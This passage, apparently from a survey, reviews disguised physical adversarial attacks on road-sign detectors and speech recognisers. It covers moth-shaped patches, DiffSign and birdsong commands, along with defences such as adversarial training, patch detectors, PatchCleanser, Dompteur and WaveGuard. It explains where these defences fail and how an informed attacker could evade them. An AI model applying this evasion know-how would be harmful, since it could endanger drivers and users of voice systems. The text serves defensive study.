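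| Odd stop sign (Sato and colleagues) | Diffusion model, no search | Free-standing | A Tesla displayed a stop sign for 8 of 11 prints | 82 people; 7% saw a stop sign when the text was changed |
| Roadside picture (MAGIC) | Image generator directed by language-model agents | Chosen by an agent | Three prints fooled YOLOv10 | None; a language model rated the pictures |
| Roadside logo or graffiti (DiffSign) | Diffusion model guided by a detector's gradients | Free-standing | Two production cars; 97% of runs | 121 people; 41% thought it likely in daily life |
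| Birdsong over a word (Yakura and colleagues) | GAN trained during the attack | Start time not searched | None | 25 listeners; none suspicious |
| Half-second chirp (Li and colleagues) | None; kept close to a bird recording | Any time during the word | Rooms and a car; 78% to 100% of commands changed | None |
| Command in a song (Yuan and colleagues) | None; gradient search on a song | Throughout the song | Loudspeaker; 60% to 96% of words recognised | 204 listeners; none identified the command |

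Only the study of odd stop signs and DiffSign tested a disguise on both a production car and people, and both put their pictures beside the road rather than on a real sign. No study of disguises that go on a real sign asked viewers whether the result looked ordinary. Drivers and road crews are the first defence against disguises such as a moth or a scrawl, but nobody has measured how often they would notice one.

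### Why training against small changes is not enough

Adversarial training is one of the most effective ways to protect a classifier from imperceptible attacks. During training, a program attacks each picture *x* and teaches the classifier the correct label *y* for the result. If θ stands for the classifier's weights, training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+v,\,y)\Big]$$

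The inner search finds the most harmful perturbation within the limit ε, and the outer one adjusts the weights to withstand it. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the training includes no change as large as the moth's 0.4. The classifier may still withstand the moth, but the training gives no reason to expect it. Mathematical guarantees like the one on the digit classifier that Song and colleagues fooled also cover only perturbations within ε. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences against small perturbations might not work against patches.

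Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), using the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They digitally added the stickers to 40 stop-sign images and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. Most versions of adversarial training did little better than no defence. The best version raised its limit on pixel changes in stages from 4 to 16 on the 8-bit scale, but still classified fewer than half of the signs correctly under the stronger attacks.

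Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common label, did somewhat better than adversarial training, with an accuracy slightly above 60%. Smoothing did worse than adversarial training against the adversarial eyeglasses of Sharif and colleagues, where its accuracy was below 20%. The best adversarial training still left accuracy below 40% and lowered accuracy on clean faces by about 20 percentage points.

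Wu and colleagues considered whether the training had failed or had prepared the classifiers for the wrong attack. The same classifiers held up much better against the small perturbations they had trained on, which supports the second explanation.

Wu and colleagues responded by changing the attack used in training. The program places a rectangle where it does the most harm and can fill it with any pattern. They report high robustness against the eyeglasses, the stickers and Brown's patch. This approach suits disguised attacks because the defender doesn't have to guess the disguise. Any moth that fits inside the rectangle is a pattern the program could have tried. But the program can try only a tiny share of the possible patterns, so a moth could still succeed, and the group did not test any.

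### Looking for the patch

Another option is to detect the patch and then ignore it or raise an alarm. Ordinary patches are fairly easy to detect. Pavlitskaya and colleagues describe them as chaotic, brightly coloured and more like random noise than real objects. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) found that a small network could tell attacked pictures from clean ones with 90% accuracy after training on 500 of each.

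The test used equal numbers of attacked and clean pictures, which makes such a detector look better than it is. If it were also wrong about 10% of clean pictures on the road, a car that passed 200 ordinary signs in a day would raise about 20 false alarms, and the driver would soon learn to ignore them.

Familiar patches are also easier to detect than new ones. *The Unseen Adversaries* combined features from a pretrained image network with simple classifiers and trained each detector on one of ten patches. Detectors using VGG16 features recognised their training patch about 99% of the time, but features from a Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, worked better on the other nine patches. Scores on familiar patches are therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for unfamiliar ones.

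A realistic patch is harder to detect because it lacks the noisy texture. It looks like a moth, a dog or a logo, and real ones are common. A detector that rejected everything resembling a moth would also reject pictures with real insects. The lack of noisy texture may also be why the masking program that Lin and colleagues tested failed against their own patch. Zheng and colleagues found that more varied training helps, but a leaf has no adversarial texture for a detector to learn.

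An attacker who knows about a defence can also design the patch to get around it. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) broke two earlier defences, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, by including their image processing in the attack's calculations. A defence's detection rate against existing patches is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

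### Defences tried on DiffSign

Ma and colleagues tested several defences against DiffSign, starting with five simple filters applied to images before YOLOv5 processed them. The filters were JPEG compression, brightness-level reduction, random noise, median blur and non-local means, which smooths a picture by averaging similar areas. At high strength, all but brightness-level reduction weakened the attack, but some false signs still fooled the detector. These filters mostly disturb fine detail, while DiffSign probably relies more on broad features that remain after filtering.

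Adding noise can even help an attacker. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, patches forced their target label on ResNet-18 in 46% of pictures, and in 77% to 78% once the pictures also contained noise. The network had not been trained for noise, so the noise weakened its grip on the correct label more than it weakened the patch. (A Vision Transformer gave the target label in less than 1% of pictures without noise and up to 6% with it. But the patches had been designed on three older networks, so this does not show how it would fare against a patch designed for it.)

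Ma and colleagues then tried three defences that look for patches:

| Defence | How it works | DiffSign's success rate | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A second detector finds and removes patches | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | A network outlines suspicious regions and masks them | 58% | not reported |
| NutNet | A generative model picks out regions unlike clean images | 44% | 4% |

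Without a defence, DiffSign's success rate on YOLOv5 was 82.2%, and NAPGuard had almost no effect on it. NutNet stopped about half of the attacks, but it did so by hiding nearly everything. A car that used it would be about 11 times as likely to report the false sign as a real one.

Ma and colleagues argue that DiffSign's pictures are so similar to real signs that these defences must either remove both or keep both. NAPGuard's results fit this argument, but NutNet removed real signs more often than DiffSign's pictures. SAC's 58% is hard to judge without knowing how many real signs it removed.

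The most promising result came from ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's content agrees with the model's label. It caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even though people might not have been able to read that text. But lettering that gets past ContraNet may also make people see a real stop sign, which would work against the attacker. Ma and colleagues suggest making models pay more attention to text, in line with the text-reading check that Sato and colleagues tried. Neither idea would obviously catch a moth on a real stop sign, where the word "STOP" is genuine, unless the moth changes the label to one that the text contradicts.

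### Masking every part of the picture

If a defence works whatever the patch looks like, a disguise gives the attacker no advantage. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, achieved this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture. The defender has to assume a maximum patch size but does not need to know where the patch is. With the standard set of 36 overlapping masks, at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. The program then works as follows:

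1. It covers the picture with each mask in turn and records the classifier's label each time. If all 36 labels agree, it reports that label.
2. If they disagree, it examines each mask that led to a minority label. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree with the minority label, it reports that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it reports the majority label.

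Suppose someone puts a patch that looks like a moth on a stop sign. Most of the masks miss the patch, so the classifier outputs "speed limit 80". One mask covers it, and the classifier outputs "stop". The program keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. The patch stays covered, so the classifier outputs "stop" every time, and the program returns "stop".

The program provably returns the correct label if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. It can't return a wrong label in step 1, because the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label and breaks the agreement. It can't return one in step 2 either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is in the minority and passes the test in step 2, so the program never reaches step 3. The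 proof holds for any pixels inside the patch, whether they show a moth, a leaf or random noise.

To certify a labelled test picture, Xiang and colleagues check every pair of masks on the clean version. The certified accuracy is the share of pictures that pass, and no patch of the assumed size can push the classifier's accuracy on the test set below it. Because the check needs the correct label, a car can't use it to determine whether the sign ahead would pass.

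The table shows the results for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. Without the defence, its accuracy on clean pictures was 84.8%.

| Patch, as a share of the picture | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8.2% | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |

The 64-pixel moth covers 4.6% of an ImageNet picture, so certified accuracy for a patch that size should lie between 46.1% and 59.0%. The defence therefore covers the moth, but with a guarantee for only about half of the pictures. The moth program also rotates its patches. If it turned a whole square by 45 degrees, the defender would have to plan for an upright square of twice the area, or about 9% of the picture, and certified accuracy would fall slightly below 46.1%. The largest moth on the stop sign covered 25% of the picture, which corresponds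 to the last row.

Certified accuracy falls for larger patches because the masks have to grow as well. For a picture *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* masks along each side, the distance *s* between masks and the width *m* of each mask are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil\qquad\qquad m=p+s-1$$

Xiang and colleagues used pictures 224 pixels wide, in which the moth would be 48 pixels wide. With six masks along each side, *s* is 30 and *m* is 77. Each mask covers about 12% of the picture, so the classifier must still be right when two masks hide almost a quarter of it.

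This could be a serious problem for road signs, because a single digit can be all that distinguishes "30" from "80". If a mask covers that digit, the classifier has to guess and the sign fails certification. A mask could also make a classifier misread a merge sign, as the leaves and snowballs did. And although masking removes an adversarial texture, it can't restore the part of a sign that an object hides. Still, certified accuracy was 95.3% for a 3% patch on a set of only ten kinds of object, which suggests that a sign classifier with few labels might also do well.

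The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape and number, and it fails if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. Overestimating the size is safer, since it barely affects accuracy on clean pictures and lowers certified accuracy gradually. In a test on 500 pictures, preparing for any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including long thin ones, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two 1% squares and 63.2% for one 2% square. Ji and colleagues' rim pattern would be even harder to defend against, because a rectangle large enough to cover the whole ring would also cover the sign.

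The standard version of PatchCleanser takes about 672 milliseconds per picture. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in that time. With fewer masks, the time falls to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy for a 2% patch falls to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel or checking only some video frames. PatchCleanser also protects only a classifier, so it would not stop an attack that keeps the detector from finding the sign.

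When an earlier masking defence, Minority Reports, finds a disagreement, it only raises an alarm. This is easier to guarantee, and its certified accuracy reached 74.3% for a patch covering 2% of the image. But an attacker could make it raise alarms constantly, which is a problem for a vehicle with no driver to take over.

### Checks across frames and against maps

A moving car records a sign many times, so it could require several detections to match before accepting them. As with the raindrops and leaves, this check works better against brief errors than against an object fixed to the sign.

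Such a rule also changes which attacks are easy. With spatial memorization, one detection at any of five moments is enough for the car to store a sign. Suppose instead that the car needs detections at three of the five, and treat the moments as independent, as before. If an attack works half the time at each moment, the new rule changes its chances over a whole approach as follows:

| Rule | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds |
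|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Three detections needed | 50% | 50% |

The stricter rule makes false signs harder to insert but real signs easier to hide. It would do little against DiffSign in daylight, when its stop-sign picture is detected in 85.4% of frames and would still pass the three-detection rule about 98% of the time. At night the picture is detected in 47.8% of frames, and its chance of passing would fall from 96% under the looser rule to 46%. These estimates assume that frames are independent. Real frames are less so, and the true benefit is probably smaller.

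Like masking, a check against a map does not depend on what the disguise looks like, but it is more useful against hidden signs than against false ones. As a compromise, when the camera and map disagree, the car could look again from closer up or ask the driver before making a large change of speed. The defence tests on DiffSign did not include map checks or checks for agreement between frames, so their effect against that attack is unmeasured.

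### Forcing a speech attack to be heard

In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tried to make attacks on speech recognition audible rather than prevent them all. They assumed that a determined attacker will always find a way to fool a recogniser, but that an attack is less dangerous if people can hear it. Their system, Dompteur, removes the sounds that people cannot hear, using the same model of masking that Schönherr and colleagues had used for their attack.

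Let *S(t, k)* be the strength of the recording at time *t* and frequency *k*, and *H(t, k)* the threshold of hearing there, both in decibels. Dompteur deletes every component for which

$$S(t,k)\le H(t,k)+\Phi$$

At Φ = 0, the first filter removes only sounds that people should be unable to hear. Higher values also remove quiet sounds that people can hear. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The group then trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech so that it learned to do without the missing parts. An ordinary Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered recordings, so it had relied on some of those parts.

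The group attacked Dompteur with full knowledge of both filters, trying to make it transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". They repeated the attack with recordings of birds and of music.

| Filtering | Speech | Birds | Music | Noise level in bird recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 9.6 dB below the birdsong |
| Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 2.2 dB above it |
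| Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 12.3 dB above it |

When the filter was set to the ordinary threshold of hearing, every attack still worked. With aggressive filtering, only five of the attacks using bird recordings worked, and their noise had about 17 times the power of the birdsong. At Φ = 14, none of the speech attacks succeeded, but the word error rate on ordinary speech rose to 7.83%. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12 against an attacker with full access, despite the loss of accuracy.

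They also asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of original and attacked recordings of speech, music and birds. Listeners could easily tell attacks on Dompteur from the originals, which shows that the system had forced the perturbation into the audible range. The researchers did not ask whether the recordings seemed suspicious, and people can notice a change without suspecting an attack. Many people who heard Yuan and colleagues' altered songs noticed something odd but blamed the loudspeaker.

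A disguised sound exploits this gap, since its designer wants people to hear it. Suppose the threshold at one frequency is 30 dB and Φ is 12, so Dompteur deletes anything below 42 dB. A hidden hiss at 25 dB is removed, but a chirp at 50 dB reaches the recogniser intact. The bird recordings in the test don't show how well this would work, because the perturbation was noise added to the birdsong rather than the birdsong itself.

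Dompteur might still weaken such an attack. It would remove the quieter parts of a chirp, and a recogniser trained on what people hear may be harder to mislead. The frequency filter could also help, because parts of birdsong are higher than the frequencies that matter most for speech. In a separate test without the hearing model, narrowing the range from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz cut the attack's successes from 18 to 11 out of 20, but raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 5.90% to 6.40%. Nobody has tried either filter on a generated chirp.

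### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a detection method that does not depend on whether people can hear the attack. The program transcribes a recording, alters the recording slightly and transcribes it again. The alteration should barely change the transcript of ordinary speech, but it often disrupts a finely tuned attack, so the program flags any recording whose two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. In one example, the first transcript was "browse to evil dot com", and the second was close to what the speaker had said.

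The best way to alter the recording was to reduce it to a Mel spectrogram, a coarse chart of how loud each pitch range is over time, and rebuild the sound from that. This discards much of the fine structure but keeps what a listener needs to follow the words. This method detected three earlier targeted attacks with 100% accuracy, including one designed to survive room echoes, and detected an attack that only garbles the text with 92% accuracy.

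Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own defence, requiring both transcripts to contain the attacker's sentence. The results depended on how loud the perturbation could be relative to the speech:

| Relative loudness | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| −23.5 dB | 84.0% |
| −15.1 dB | 50.0% |

At 50%, the detector is no better than chance. The group counts the defence as a success because an attacker has to make the perturbation clearly audible to push the detector that low. That standard is fair for attacks meant to be imperceptible, but a disguised attack can be audible. The chirps of Li and colleagues worked when they were only 10 to 12 dB quieter than the speaker's voice. The two papers measure loudness differently, but such a chirp is probably well within the range where an informed attacker could defeat WaveGuard.

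An attacker who did not know about WaveGuard would find it harder to evade, since loudness alone does not make the two transcripts agree. The check adds little delay when the two transcriptions run in parallel, because rebuilding the sound took about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. Hussain and colleagues did not test WaveGuard on birdsong or any other disguised sound.
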